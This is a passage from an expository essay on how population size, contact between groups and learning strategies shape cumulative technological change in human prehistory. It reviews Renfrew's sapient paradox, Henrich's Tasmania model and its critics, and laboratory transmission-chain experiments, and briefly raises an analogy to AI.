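# Population size, settlement and the pace of technological change, in human history and in AI

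## The long delay between modern humans and rapid technological change

Human technology has changed at a very uneven pace. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and until about 11,000 years ago every member of the species lived by hunting and gathering, with long stretches in which tools hardly changed. Farming, cities, writing and engines have all appeared since then. Archaeologists, anthropologists and economists have proposed several reasons for the delay. Some of these concern how many people there were, how much contact they had with one another, and whether they stayed in one place. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed these ideas to ask whether the abilities of AI systems might also jump after a slow start.

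### A timeline

In *Becoming Human*, a lecture to the British Academy, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) said that early modern humans appeared nearly 200,000 years ago. Newer work has pushed back his early dates. Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, list fossils up to 315,000 years old that mix modern and archaic features. The earliest ornaments Renfrew described were pierced seashells from Blombos Cave in South Africa, where someone had also scored crossing lines into a piece of ochre, an iron-rich pigment. *The Origins of Fashion* starts the record of ornaments with North African shells more than twice as old, though these had natural holes and people did little more than choose and string them.

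The Upper Palaeolithic began much later, about 45,000 years ago according to *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*. Cave art, personal ornaments and long-distance exchange became common in western Europe during this period.

| Years ago (approximate) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 315,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud, Morocco | Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues |
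| 160,000 | First shell ornaments, North Africa | *The Origins of Fashion* |
| 70,000 | Engraved ochre at Blombos Cave | Renfrew |
| 60,000–50,000 | Main dispersal out of Africa | Renfrew |
| 45,000 | Upper Palaeolithic in western Europe | *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points* |
| 12,000 | End of the last ice age | Renfrew |
| 11,000 | First settled villages in western Asia, with farming soon after | Renfrew |
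| Just under 6,000 | First cities, in Mesopotamia, with writing soon after | Renfrew |
| 250 | Industrialisation, beginning in Britain | General history |

If these dates are right, about 96 percent of the species' existence had passed before anyone lived in a village. Assuming 25 years to a generation, there were about 12,000 generations before the first villages and there have been about 440 since.

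### The sapient paradox

Renfrew called this gap the sapient paradox. In the abstract of his 2013 CARTA talk, *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, he noted that the species and its genetic basis are 200,000 years old but that radical changes in behaviour mostly came after farming began, and asked, "So what took so long?" He split human development into a "speciation" phase, in which the species took its genetic form, and a "tectonic" phase (from the Greek for carpenter), in which people built new ways of life through their dealings with the material world. In the 2005 lecture he started the second phase with the dispersal out of Africa, but in the later abstract he started it with farming. The unexplained delay is therefore anywhere from 50,000 to 190,000 years, depending on the version.

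The puzzle rests on the premise that people who lived long before farming had minds much like those of people today. Renfrew argued for this from the fact that every living population has full language. These populations separated after the dispersal some 60,000 years ago, and it is hard to see how each could have acquired language on its own afterwards, so their common ancestors must already have had it. Renfrew went further, arguing that a child born 60,000 years ago would have differed very little in innate capacity from one born today, and he attributed everything since, from villages to warfare, to culture.

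Renfrew's reasoning about language is good, and it may apply further back in time than he took it. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced DNA from 28 ancient people. They put the split between ancient southern Africans and everyone else at about 300,000 years ago, and detected no inflow of genes to the south until about 1,400 years ago. If people on both sides of that split share a capacity such as language, the simplest guess is that the capacity is older than the split. But genes probably flowed out of southern Africa in pulses, perhaps as early as 70,000 years ago, and could have carried a newer trait with them. Estimates of the split also differ widely. *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* puts the earliest division among living populations at only 120,000 to 135,000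 years ago.

The further claim, about innate capacity in general, has weaker support. Similar bodies and shared ancestry are much better evidence of a common origin than of how people thought. The people of Jebel Irhoud had faces very like modern ones and brains within today's range of size, but *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* notes that their braincases were elongated, where modern ones are round. According to *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, brain shape reached its present range only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. It is unclear how, if at all, the rounder shape affected thinking. Brains do not fossilise, so specialists work from endocasts, casts of the inside of the skull. *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) points out that an endocast preserves a few gross features of a brain, while the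 brain's function also depends on microscopic structure, wiring and chemistry.

Genetics has not settled the matter either. One variant of the gene *TKTL1* looked promising because laboratory work had linked it to the growth of more neurons in the frontal lobe, and earlier researchers had reported it in 99.97 percent of modern humans and in no Neanderthals. But Jakobsson and colleagues found the older, Neanderthal-like version in 27 percent of the ancient southern African sample, and it is just as common today among the Khoe-San, the region's indigenous peoples. The newer variant therefore cannot be what makes a mind modern.

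Some genetic evidence counts against the assumption that early modern humans had minds roughly equal to ours. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* reports that variants associated with brain surface, brain volume and intelligence arose more recently than variants associated with other traits. Discover's *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation* discusses John Hawks's criticism that Renfrew treated the genome as unchanged for 50,000 years. The criticism is fair, but a genome can change without affecting what people are able to learn. Roughly equal minds remain a reasonable working assumption, though it is safer for people living 60,000 years ago than for those living 300,000 years ago.

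### Cumulative culture and the ratchet

If capable brains were not enough, something else had to accumulate, and the usual candidate is know-how. In cumulative culture, innovations build up over generations into skills and tools that no single person could have invented. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, describes the mechanism as a ratchet effect, in which people tend to keep a useful change once it has spread, and the next improvement starts from there.

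*The archaeology of climate change* uses weapons as an example of how technology builds up over generations. Toolmaking began with knocking flakes off a stone, and people gradually added steps until they were making compound projectile weapons, which combined many materials in a long sequence of operations. To make a stone-tipped arrow, for example, someone has to shape the point, find and straighten a shaft, and prepare a glue or binding that will hold on impact. People could start improving the glue only after someone had thought of fixing a stone to a stick, and a clever person who grew up alone would probably get no further than the sharp flake, if that far. Chimpanzees also have local traditions of tool use, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* finds no evidence so far of ratcheting in chimpanzees beyond tools of three parts.

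Unlike a ratchet, culture can go backwards. Derex says groups can lose useful skills when their population becomes too small or too isolated, or when something cuts learners off from the people who have those skills. Derex also warns that the field has no agreed definition of "cumulative". Some researchers now think human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new kinds of things as well as better versions of old ones.

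### What "population" can mean

Since know-how can be lost when too few people hold it, the number of people should matter. But "population" can mean several things. Headcount is the number of people, and density is the number per unit of land. Connectivity is how many others each person or group can learn from, and how fast information spreads among them. The effective cultural population is the number of people whose knowledge can reach a learner.

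A population's density and its connectivity can easily differ. Five thousand desert foragers who live far apart but meet every year to trade, marry and talk would have very low density and high connectivity. If the same five thousand people lived in neighbouring valleys and avoided anyone from another valley, their density would be higher but their connectivity lower, because a child in any one valley would learn from a few hundred people at most.

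Population geneticists have a stricter notion, effective population size, and Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, worked out what it means for culture. They object to equating it with "the population that shares information", because the details of who learns from whom matter too. The strict measure is the size of an idealised population, in which every learner picks a model at random, that would undergo the same amount of random change as the real one. For a population of constant size it is

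$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}$$

where $N$ is the headcount and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in how many learners copy each person. When everyone has the same chance of being a model, the variance is about 1 and the effective size about equals the headcount. Now suppose that in a community of 1,000 only ten master potters teach, and each trains 100 pupils. The variance rises to 99, and the effective size for pottery falls to about 10. The same community might have an effective size near 1,000 for songs, which anyone can pick up from anyone, so every skill has its own figure.

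Current headcount can be a poor guide to cultural variety because a population's past size also matters. Deffner and colleagues compare a population of 1,000 that had crashed to ten people ten generations earlier with one that had held steady at 500. The larger population has an effective size of only about 92. With the same rate of innovation in both, they expect it to hold about 41 variants of a cultural trait, against 223 in the smaller one. The calculation uses assumptions from genetics, and they acknowledge that culture may recover from a crash much faster than genes do. In their simulations of separate groups, even a little exchange produced high diversity regardless of effective size, so effective size alone is not a reliable guide to variety either.

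Many figures for ancient populations are genetic effective sizes, which can be far smaller than headcounts. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues, for instance, infer an ancestral population with an effective size of 15,000 to 18,000. Humanity today has an effective size of around 10,000 and a headcount of about eight billion.

### Rival explanations for the delay

One explanation is that a late change in the brain, such as better working memory, made faster innovation possible. One version dates this change to about 100,000 years ago. But *The acheulean handaxe* notes that markers of modern behaviour appear at African sites from about 90,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later return. An inherited improvement should not come and go like this.

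According to the population size hypothesis, larger populations of people who learn from one another keep and build more complex technology. Some supporters emphasize the connections between people more than their number.

Climate is a third candidate explanation. *The sapient paradox* (Donald, 2009), a review of work by Renfrew and others, raises the possibility that the ice age ruled out farming and that people took it up fairly quickly once conditions allowed.

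According to the risk hypothesis, people make more tools, and more specialised ones, where failing to get food is more likely or would have worse consequences. A simple toolkit may therefore reflect a low risk of going hungry rather than a small or isolated group.

Social institutions such as rules about property, exchange and inheritance change what is worth making and storing. Renfrew's own answer to the sapient paradox relies on new ideas of property that came with settled farming.

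These explanations overlap more than their supporters sometimes acknowledge. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues modelled how climate changed the size and connectivity of African populations over 200,000 years, and found that many known innovations date from periods when populations were growing or in wider contact. If that is right, climate influenced innovation partly through its effect on population. But they stress that a match in timing does not establish a cause, and that some innovations do not fit the pattern.

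### Was there a sudden change at all?

Some researchers deny that modern behaviour emerged suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago, which *Expanding the causal menu* describes as the long-held orthodox view. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence and found no threshold at which a complete "modernity package" appears. Innovations appear at different times in different regions and last for different lengths of time. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico's argument that symbols cannot mark out a modernity unique to *Homo sapiens*, because archaeologists have also found pigments, pierced beads and burials associated with Neanderthals.

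This is a strong case against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but a much weaker one against an acceleration 10,000 years ago. Scerri and Will themselves describe long periods of stasis, and a scattered population that needed many millennia to reach the "critical mass" for the ratchet effect.

A bolder claim is that there was no long delay before farming either. Donald tentatively suggested this, noting that people built boats, painted caves and learned to navigate during the supposed delay, so progress may have been gradual all along. The idea has some merit, because anything that compounds slowly looks flat for a very long time and then steep, without any special event at the bend. But Donald still accepted that change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago, and even if the curve were perfectly smooth, we would still need to explain why it rose so slowly for so long.

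One question is why villages, cities and engines came when they did and not 50,000 years earlier. Another is whether similar causes govern the pace of change in AI. The nearest counterparts to population in AI are the number of systems at work and how much each can learn from the others. The material they learn from can also change.

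## Mathematical models of how small populations lose skills

A small group can lose a craft if its only expert dies before teaching anyone. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation for why a group might also get worse at a craft when it still has experts and everyone tries to learn from the best of them. Most later work on population and technology has either built on his explanation or argued with it. Henrich was trying to account for the very simple toolkit of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

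### Henrich's model step by step

Henrich imagined a population of N people who all learn the same skill, such as making arrows. Each person has a skill level, z. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Learners can watch what the expert does but have to guess at much of the rest, so nobody makes an exact copy. Most end up worse than the expert, but a few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that worked.

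He described the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The gap between the expert's skill and the most common result is α, and the spread of the results is β. The long tail pulls the average result above the most common one by 0.577β, so the average loss in copying is α − 0.577β. (Later writers often call α itself the average loss, which is slightly loose.)

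Average skill changes from one generation to the next for two reasons. Learners gain by starting from the best person instead of an average one, and they lose by copying imperfectly. If $z_h$ is the best person's skill and $\bar z$ is the average,

$$\Delta\bar z = (z_h - \bar z) - (\alpha - 0.577\beta)$$

The gain depends on the size of the population, because a larger group is likely to contain a more exceptional person. On a Gumbel curve, the average lies 0.577β above the peak, and the best of N people lies about β(0.577 + ln N) above it. The gap between them is therefore β ln N. Putting this into the first equation gives Henrich's result:

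$$\Delta\bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Variation in learners' mistakes helps a population keep its skills. If everyone made the same mistakes, no learner would ever beat the expert, and each generation would be a little worse than the last. When mistakes vary widely, some turn out to be improvements, and the next generation copies the learners who made them.

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for N gives the critical population size, below which average skill falls:

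$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

If α is seven times β, the critical size is about 616 learners. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it is about 4,550. A single learner has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the expert at the easier skill and a 1 in 8,100 chance at the harder one. With 616 people learning the easier skill, at least one surpasses the expert in about 43 percent of generations, and those gains just make up for the losses in the other generations.

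| Learners (N) | Change per generation, easier skill (α/β = 7) | Change per generation, harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.90β | −2.90β |
| 500 | −0.21β | −2.21β |
| 1,000 | +0.48β | −1.52β |
| 2,000 | +1.18β | −0.82β |
| 4,000 | +1.87β | −0.13β |
| 8,000 | +2.56β | +0.56β |

A population of 1,000 gets better at the easier skill while getting worse at the harder one. Henrich therefore expected people in Tasmania to keep or improve their simple tools and to lose the ones that were hardest to learn.

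The table also shows that returns to population diminish. Each doubling of N adds the same 0.69β, so going from 500 learners to 1,000 helps as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. The critical population size grows exponentially with difficulty, increasing by a factor of 2.7 each time α/β rises by one.

N is the effective cultural population, which can be much smaller or larger than the headcount. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He counted only one sex, because men and women did different work, and left out children and the oldest fifth of adults. That left about 800 learners for a given craft, enough to sustain a skill with α/β of up to about 7.3. Before the sea rose, the pool of learners for the same craft could include people across southern Australia. If that pool was ten times as large, it could have sustained a ratio of about 9.6.

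### What the equation leaves out

In the model as written, average skill rises or falls forever. Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* simulates the case where α is 30 and β is 15, for which the critical size is just over four. Average skill rises linearly with 100 learners and falls linearly with one. Mesoudi calls this unrealistic and suggests letting α grow as skill improves, since advanced techniques are harder to learn. Progress would then stop once α had risen to β(0.577 + ln N), so population size would limit how high skill can rise as well as how fast.

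That ceiling would rise very slowly as the population grew. Eight million learners is 10,000 times Henrich's 800, but the hardest skill they could sustain has a ratio of only 16.5, compared with 7.3 for Henrich's 800. If a population doubled at regular intervals, its ceiling would rise by the same amount each time, so progress would be steady but would not accelerate. The model therefore explains why small groups stagnate or lose skills better than it explains why technological progress accelerated.

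According to *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019), the model also requires some people to have implausibly high levels of skill to work as claimed. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested this dependence by replacing the Gumbel curve with a normal distribution, in which extreme talent is rarer. Population size still had an effect, but a somewhat weaker one, so explaining a given loss of skill would require a larger fall in population.

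There is a little direct evidence on the shape of the curve. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply to critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, cited a study by Bell of Tongan women learning a revived weaving technique. The women's skill levels followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β made losses plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough. This is reassuring, but it covers only one craft in one place.

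### Adding contact between groups

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, adapted the model to explain the gain in technology in the Upper Palaeolithic and why it came at different times in different regions. They also made the learning more realistic. Each child first learns from a parent, with the usual copying losses. The child can then choose a second teacher from the adults who are more skilled than the child, and is more likely to choose a highly skilled one. The child tries to copy this teacher and keeps the result only if it is better. Once all the children have learned, they replace the adults.

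Powell and colleagues also divided the population into groups and let people move between them. More movement had the same effect on skill as making a single isolated group larger. An expert in one of ten isolated groups can teach only a tenth of the people, and if that group loses the technique, it can't relearn it from the others. When people move between groups, a good technique can reach all ten, and any of them can improve it further. Higher population density can have a similar effect, because people who live closer together have more chances to exchange skills.

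A region could therefore gain more complex technology without gaining any people. This also makes the theory harder to test. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the model confounds the effects of density and migration, so an archaeologist who finds better tools cannot tell from the tools alone whether the region had more people or more visits.

### Whom people copy

Both models assume that learners seek out skilled people. Vaesen reran Powell and colleagues' model with other rules for choosing whom to copy. When children picked their second teacher at random, the effect of population size nearly vanished, persisting only in very small groups. When they conformed, by copying people whose skill was close to the most common level, the effect vanished. Larger groups do better in the original model because they contain more outstanding people, which helps only if learners prefer to copy them.

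Even with the original rule, Vaesen found that skill levels changed little once the effective population passed about 250, so a group of 1,000 could sustain roughly the same level as a group of 250. If so, population size could matter a great deal for scattered bands of foragers and hardly at all for later societies. But this result may be specific to one model. Henrich and colleagues point to a 2012 version by Kobayashi and Aoki in which size matters even more in large populations than it did in Henrich's model.

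Vaesen points out that assuming every learner finds the best teacher affects Henrich's argument differently from that of Powell and colleagues. Henrich wanted to explain a loss of skill, and perfect choice is the hardest case for his argument because skill would decline faster if learners chose badly. Powell and colleagues wanted to explain a gain, which the assumption makes easier, so they need evidence that people in the Upper Palaeolithic really did choose their teachers by skill.

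Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the evidence counts against population size as an explanation for these changes. Several studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In new simulations, population size had no effect on skill when children learned only from a same-sex parent.

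Henrich and colleagues replied that the 2004 paper had already dealt with parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents the rest of the time, the equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Change is slower, but the critical population size is the same for any p above zero. Population size stops mattering only when p is zero.

This is a good answer, but the equation makes it look a little stronger than it is, because it implies that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lose as much as anyone else, progress depends mainly on the learners who copy the best person, and the critical size goes up. If only one learner in five copies the best person, the population might need to be up to five times as large, or about 3,100 people for the easier skill in the table. Population size therefore still matters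 when most people learn from their parents, but the critical size can be much larger.

Henrich and colleagues argued that people combine conformity with other strategies. A young hunter might pick out the three best hunters in the community and copy whatever most of them do. This protects the learner from one expert's quirks and still favours skill. In laboratory tasks where some options clearly paid better, people mostly copied successful people.

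Henrich and colleagues also reread the field studies. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people reported learning most skills from a parent, but young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. In another Congo Basin study, Aunger found that adults' food taboos did not match their parents', even though people there describe learning as passing from parent to child. Henrich and colleagues think that interviews often capture only the first stage of learning. They add that if a learner will copy someone only when that person is, say, 20 percent better than their mother, the learner is more likely to meet such a person in a large population.

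I expect the second stage to matter most for difficult skills, which are the ones at issue, and the Aka examples fit that. The reply is therefore more convincing about living societies. But nobody has comparable evidence about how people chose their teachers 45,000 years ago, so Vaesen's objection to the explanation of the Upper Palaeolithic is still somewhat persuasive.

### What counts as complex

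Henrich's equation describes skill. Vaesen and colleagues point out that to apply it to the tools archaeologists find, supporters of the model have to treat a complex tool as one that is hard to copy. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt instead measured complexity by counting the kinds of tool and the parts in them, while Herbert Simon defined it by how much the parts depend on one another.

Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes built a model around Simon's idea in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014). They represented a technique as a string of choices, each with two options. In a simple technique, changing one choice affects only that step, while in a complex one it also changes how well other steps work, as a heavier arrowhead might call for a stiffer shaft. They compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations.

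The larger population did better when techniques were simple. When techniques had more steps, when those steps depended more on each other, or when copying errors were more frequent, the larger population still produced better individual results but lost its consistent advantage in building up improvements. Good techniques became hard to pass on intact. With 50 steps and a 1 percent chance of error at each, about 40 percent of copies contain at least one mistake. Skilled people also stood out less, so learners were less likely to choose them.

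Henrich and colleagues replied that larger populations regained their advantage when learners copied the single best person. They also argued that, over much of the range Querbes and colleagues tested, errors were so common that copies were close to random. This part of the dispute is therefore about how well learners can recognise and reach the best teacher.

Henrich and colleagues also rejected the broader complaint about definitions. They said that the 2004 model tracks know-how, and that Henrich introduced the word "complexity" only when he needed something to measure. Oswalt's counts of tool parts are a reasonable stand-in for know-how if tools with more parts are harder to learn to make. Henrich's example is the bone-tipped arrow of Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps, seven tools and ten materials. The number of parts doesn't always match the difficulty, since a finely flaked stone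 blade is a single piece and very hard to make. But Henrich and colleagues were right that the objection also applies to their critics' work, because Collard, one of those critics, had used the same kind of count in studies that found no effect of population.

### Practice and giving up

Vaesen and colleagues also objected that the model treats people's skill as fixed once they have finished copying. But people improve with practice, so a group that has lost its best teachers could compensate by spending more time learning. In Henrich's terms, practice reduces α. If it reduced α/β from 9 to 8, the critical population size would fall from 4,550 to about 1,670, enough to offset the loss of more than 60 percent of the learners.

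So practice could matter a lot, but people have limited time to practice, and a group that is short of teachers in one craft is probably short of them in others. Henrich had also argued that ordinary experience would not lift the average learner above the expert, because after a few generations people have already adopted the improvements they could discover that way. In a 2011 simulation by Mesoudi, which Henrich and colleagues cite, larger populations still built up more complex culture when there was a limit on how much each person could learn in a lifetime.

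It is also unclear what people do once their skill starts to decline. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease, and now catches 90. Henrich's argument requires it to switch to something simpler, such as hand lines. But it has fewer people to feed, so it might keep using the nets, eat more of other foods, or trade. Henrich and colleagues replied that many tools fail completely rather than gradually. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless rather than 10 percent worse, and everything they know about arrows and feathers soon becomes useless too. Each account seems right for some tools, and the model does not distinguish between them.

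The critics made a similar complaint about Powell and colleagues, saying they had assumed that growing populations always adopt more complex tools. Inuit hunters tied floats to their harpoons to tire a diving seal, but past a certain point another float only makes the harpoon harder to use. Henrich and colleagues denied that the model includes this assumption. In the model, skill rises because learners keep what works better, which need not mean adding parts.

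### Counting tools instead of measuring skill

The models so far describe how one skill gets better or worse. Researchers who compare real societies usually count the kinds of tool each one has. Small populations can lose whole kinds of tool by chance. Suppose two adults out of ten can make barbed spears, and each of ten children learns from an adult picked at random. About one time in nine, no child learns to make them. With 20 spear-makers among 100 adults, and 100 children, this would practically never happen.

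Henrich doubted that chance alone could explain Tasmania, because people can reinvent a useful tool they have lost and chance should not single out the hardest skills. But chance makes the number of tools a group has depend on population size, and this holds under many more learning rules than the effect of population size on skill. Aoki (2018), in *On the absence of a correlation between population size and 'toolkit size'*, argued that much of the confusion came from a mismatch between what the models track and what researchers can observe. When he modelled toolkit size directly, larger populations had larger toolkits whether people copied parents, random elders, successful people or the majority, even though copying parents or the majority removes the effect on skill.

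Chance loss can also reverse the diminishing returns in Henrich's equation. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models a population in which each person has some chance of inventing a tool, and the chance of losing a tool is inversely proportional to population. Doubling the population doubles the inventions and halves the rate of loss, so the toolkit ends up four times as large, or 16 times as large for tools that people invent by combining existing ones. These figures depend on a rule for loss that the modellers assumed, but they show that the effect of population can be a small fixed gain per doubling or a very large multiple, depending on what one counts and how people lose it.

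Aoki's result holds only if each population has stayed the same size long enough for its toolkit to settle. He describes three situations that would weaken or hide the link, two of which involve populations that change in size. This may help explain why surveys of hunter-gatherers have often failed to find the link.

Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues (2016), in *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity*, modelled a band that grew from 30 people to 530 and then shrank back to 30. When newborns copied one random elder, the number of cultural traits fell as the population fell. When newborns could combine what two elders knew, and each trait had a 70 percent chance of passing on, the number kept rising even as the population shrank, and the band ended with far more traits than it had at the start. When traits were harder to learn and had only a 50 percent chance of passing on, the shrinking population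 lost some of them even when newborns could learn from two elders.

### When minds are the limit

All of this assumes that there is always something more to invent and that people can learn it. Fogarty and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their main simulations, each person either has or lacks each of M possible traits. They call M the "imagination space" and treat it as a limit set by the brain. Adults occasionally invent a trait, newborns copy traits from adults, and each newborn replaces a randomly chosen adult.

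They ran this with populations of 5 to 250 and with M set at 50 or 500. The number of traits at first rose roughly in proportion to population, then levelled off as it approached M. Near that ceiling, extra people added almost no traits because there was little left to invent. Population size therefore matters most in small groups of people with capable minds.

Fogarty and colleagues suggest that stone tools might have changed so little between 600,000 and 100,000 years ago because earlier humans had low ceilings and enough people to reach them. They apply the same idea to Neanderthals. Genetic estimates of effective population do not differ greatly, at about 1,470 for Neanderthals and about 2,900 for modern humans in Europe 45,000 years ago. If Neanderthals had a lower M, they would have gained less from growing in number. But Fogarty and colleagues say that Neanderthal cognitive capacity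 is difficult, if not impossible, to assess, so any value of M for Neanderthals is a guess.

The model is more helpful on the general question of why modern humans took so long to develop more complex tools. Changes in the brain and population size are usually treated as rival explanations, but in the model either can limit the effect of the other. A change in the brain could have raised the level of skill people were able to reach long before enough of them were in contact to get near it. The change would have left little trace in their tools until the population grew.

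## Laboratory experiments on group size and contact

Henrich and his critics disagree about whom people learn from and how much they lose when they copy. Nobody can observe either in a prehistoric society, but in a laboratory researchers can set people a task, decide who sees whose work, and measure the effect of changing only the number of people or the contact between them.

### Chains and closed groups

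Most of these experiments use one of two designs. In a transmission chain, one person attempts a task, the next person sees the result and makes their own attempt, and so on. Each step counts as a generation. To make the population larger, the experimenters put several people in each generation and let every newcomer see the work of everyone in the previous generation.

*Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes an early experiment by Jacobs and Campbell from 1961. They had actors exaggerate how far a light seemed to move in a visual illusion, then replaced the actors one at a time with real volunteers. The exaggeration persisted for several generations of volunteers after the last actor left, then faded.

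In a closed group, the same people try the task many times while seeing one another's attempts. Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, point out that such a group should improve through practice alone. This matters less when researchers compare groups of different sizes, since everyone gets the same amount of practice. But no one leaves a closed group, so the design can't show whether a skill would outlast the people who have it.

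### Larger groups doing better

Maxime Derex and three colleagues published the best-known closed-group experiment in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they recruited 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In each of 15 rounds, the students could make either a simple arrowhead or a complex fishing net, which was harder to get right. They could see how well the others had done and then study one other player's design. Only the groups of 8 and 16 improved their arrowheads and kept up the quality of their nets.

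Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, responded that this method works only if players in a group behave independently, which they do not when they copy each other. Derex instead estimated that a player alone would have had an 80 percent chance of making arrowheads in the last round. This implies a 64 percent chance that neither member of a pair is making nets, but only a 3 percent chance that nobody in a group of 16 is. The real groups did not differ significantly from this prediction.

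The larger groups may therefore have kept their nets simply because they contained more people who might make one. Players in larger groups were also somewhat more likely to make nets, but that difference was not statistically significant. Derex replied that group size is supposed to work mainly by raising the chance that someone in the group has the skill. That reasonably explains how large groups keep a skill alive, but it doesn't show that people in them become better net-makers. The dispute did not concern the result for arrowheads.

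Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) used chains with either one or five people per generation. In one experiment people had to reproduce a symbol with complicated image-editing software, and in the other they had to tie a difficult set of knots. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) summarise the results in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*. In the chains with five people per generation, the symbols became more complex as people passed on increasingly good instructions, and people retained more of the skill of tying the knots. Learners in these chains had five teachers to draw on, but most copied the most successful one. This is good support for Henrich's assumption about whom people copy, at least when they can see everyone's score.

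Kempe and Mesoudi tested whether a larger group could also help by letting people combine what several others knew. They had 80 students work on a 100-piece jigsaw for 12 minutes without the picture on the box. Five chains had one student per generation and five had three, and each chain ran for four generations. Everyone started from scratch but could look at the previous generation's unfinished puzzles. The number of pieces people connected rose over the generations in the chains of three but did not rise significantly in the chains of one. In the chains of three, each generation's puzzles together also covered more of the picture over time, which suggests that students took different parts from different predecessors.

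The experiment was small, and Kempe and Mesoudi tested each kind of chain separately without testing the difference between them. One condition can easily show a significant rise and the other a non-significant one even when the true difference is modest. They do cite a similar result by Eriksson and Coultas, who found that more of a written text survived retelling when each person read two earlier versions instead of one.

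### Larger groups doing no better

Caldwell and Millen asked 300 people to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. Each person could learn from one, two or three others, depending on the condition, and each of the three conditions had ten chains of ten people. People watched for five minutes, then had five minutes to build. They earned an extra ten pence for every metre their plane flew, and on average they earned 60 pence.

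Flight distances rose significantly along the chains with one or two models but not along those with three. A direct comparison found no significant difference in improvement between the conditions, so the experiment gives no good evidence that a third model did harm, though it counts against the prediction that more models would help. The comparison is also slightly weakened because Caldwell and Millen took the two-model results from one of their earlier experiments.

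Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a larger version with 543 students in Western Australia. Their chains had eight generations of one, two or four people. Another 31 students worked alone and built eight planes in a row. Everyone threw from a chair to reduce the effect of throwing skill.

| Condition | Chains | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
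|---|---|---|
| Alone, eight attempts | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One model | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two models | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four models | 8 | −0.23 m |

The larger groups improved less in this experiment, and the difference was statistically significant. Their planes varied more, and their best first-generation plane flew further than the best one in a smaller group, as Henrich's model would predict. But the next generation failed to make use of this advantage.

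### Why more models can hurt

Caldwell and Millen blamed the pace of their experiment and did not think that having more designs to compare is harmful in itself. To give everyone the same five minutes to build, they had to bring a new person into the three-model groups every 100 seconds. Someone who chose to watch the most experienced builder might see the finished plane disappear soon after starting their own.

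Fay and colleagues removed the time pressure by letting students study each plane for a minute and a half, however many planes they were shown. They suggest that students ran out of working memory rather than time. People can hold about four chunks of information in mind at once, and a single plane takes up three: its shape, how far it flew and how to fold it. A student with four models spent only a quarter of the viewing time on the best plane and then had to remember it among three others.

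To test this, Fay and colleagues had a judge rate how closely planes resembled those of the previous generation. In every condition, the further a plane flew, the more closely students copied it. Average resemblance fell as the number of models rose, which the researchers took as support for the memory explanation.

That evidence is weaker than it seems. The judge rated 1,449 pairs of photographs, exactly the number needed to compare every plane with every plane its builder had seen. A student who copied one of four planes perfectly would therefore score high on one comparison and probably low on the other three. Average resemblance would fall with more models even if nobody's memory failed. Overload is still plausible, but Fay and colleagues mention another plausible explanation, that students may have been mixing designs. Planes in the larger groups had more folds, and a combination of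 two good designs often flies badly.

Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, object that students had to study every plane, including the bad ones, while people in Henrich's model go straight to the best teacher. They count five experiments in favour of an effect of group size and two against. The count matters less than how the experiments differ:

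| Experiment | Could learners concentrate on the best model? | Were designs easy to combine? | Did larger groups do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derex's team, arrowheads and nets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Muthukrishna's team, symbols and knots | Yes | Not for knots | Yes |
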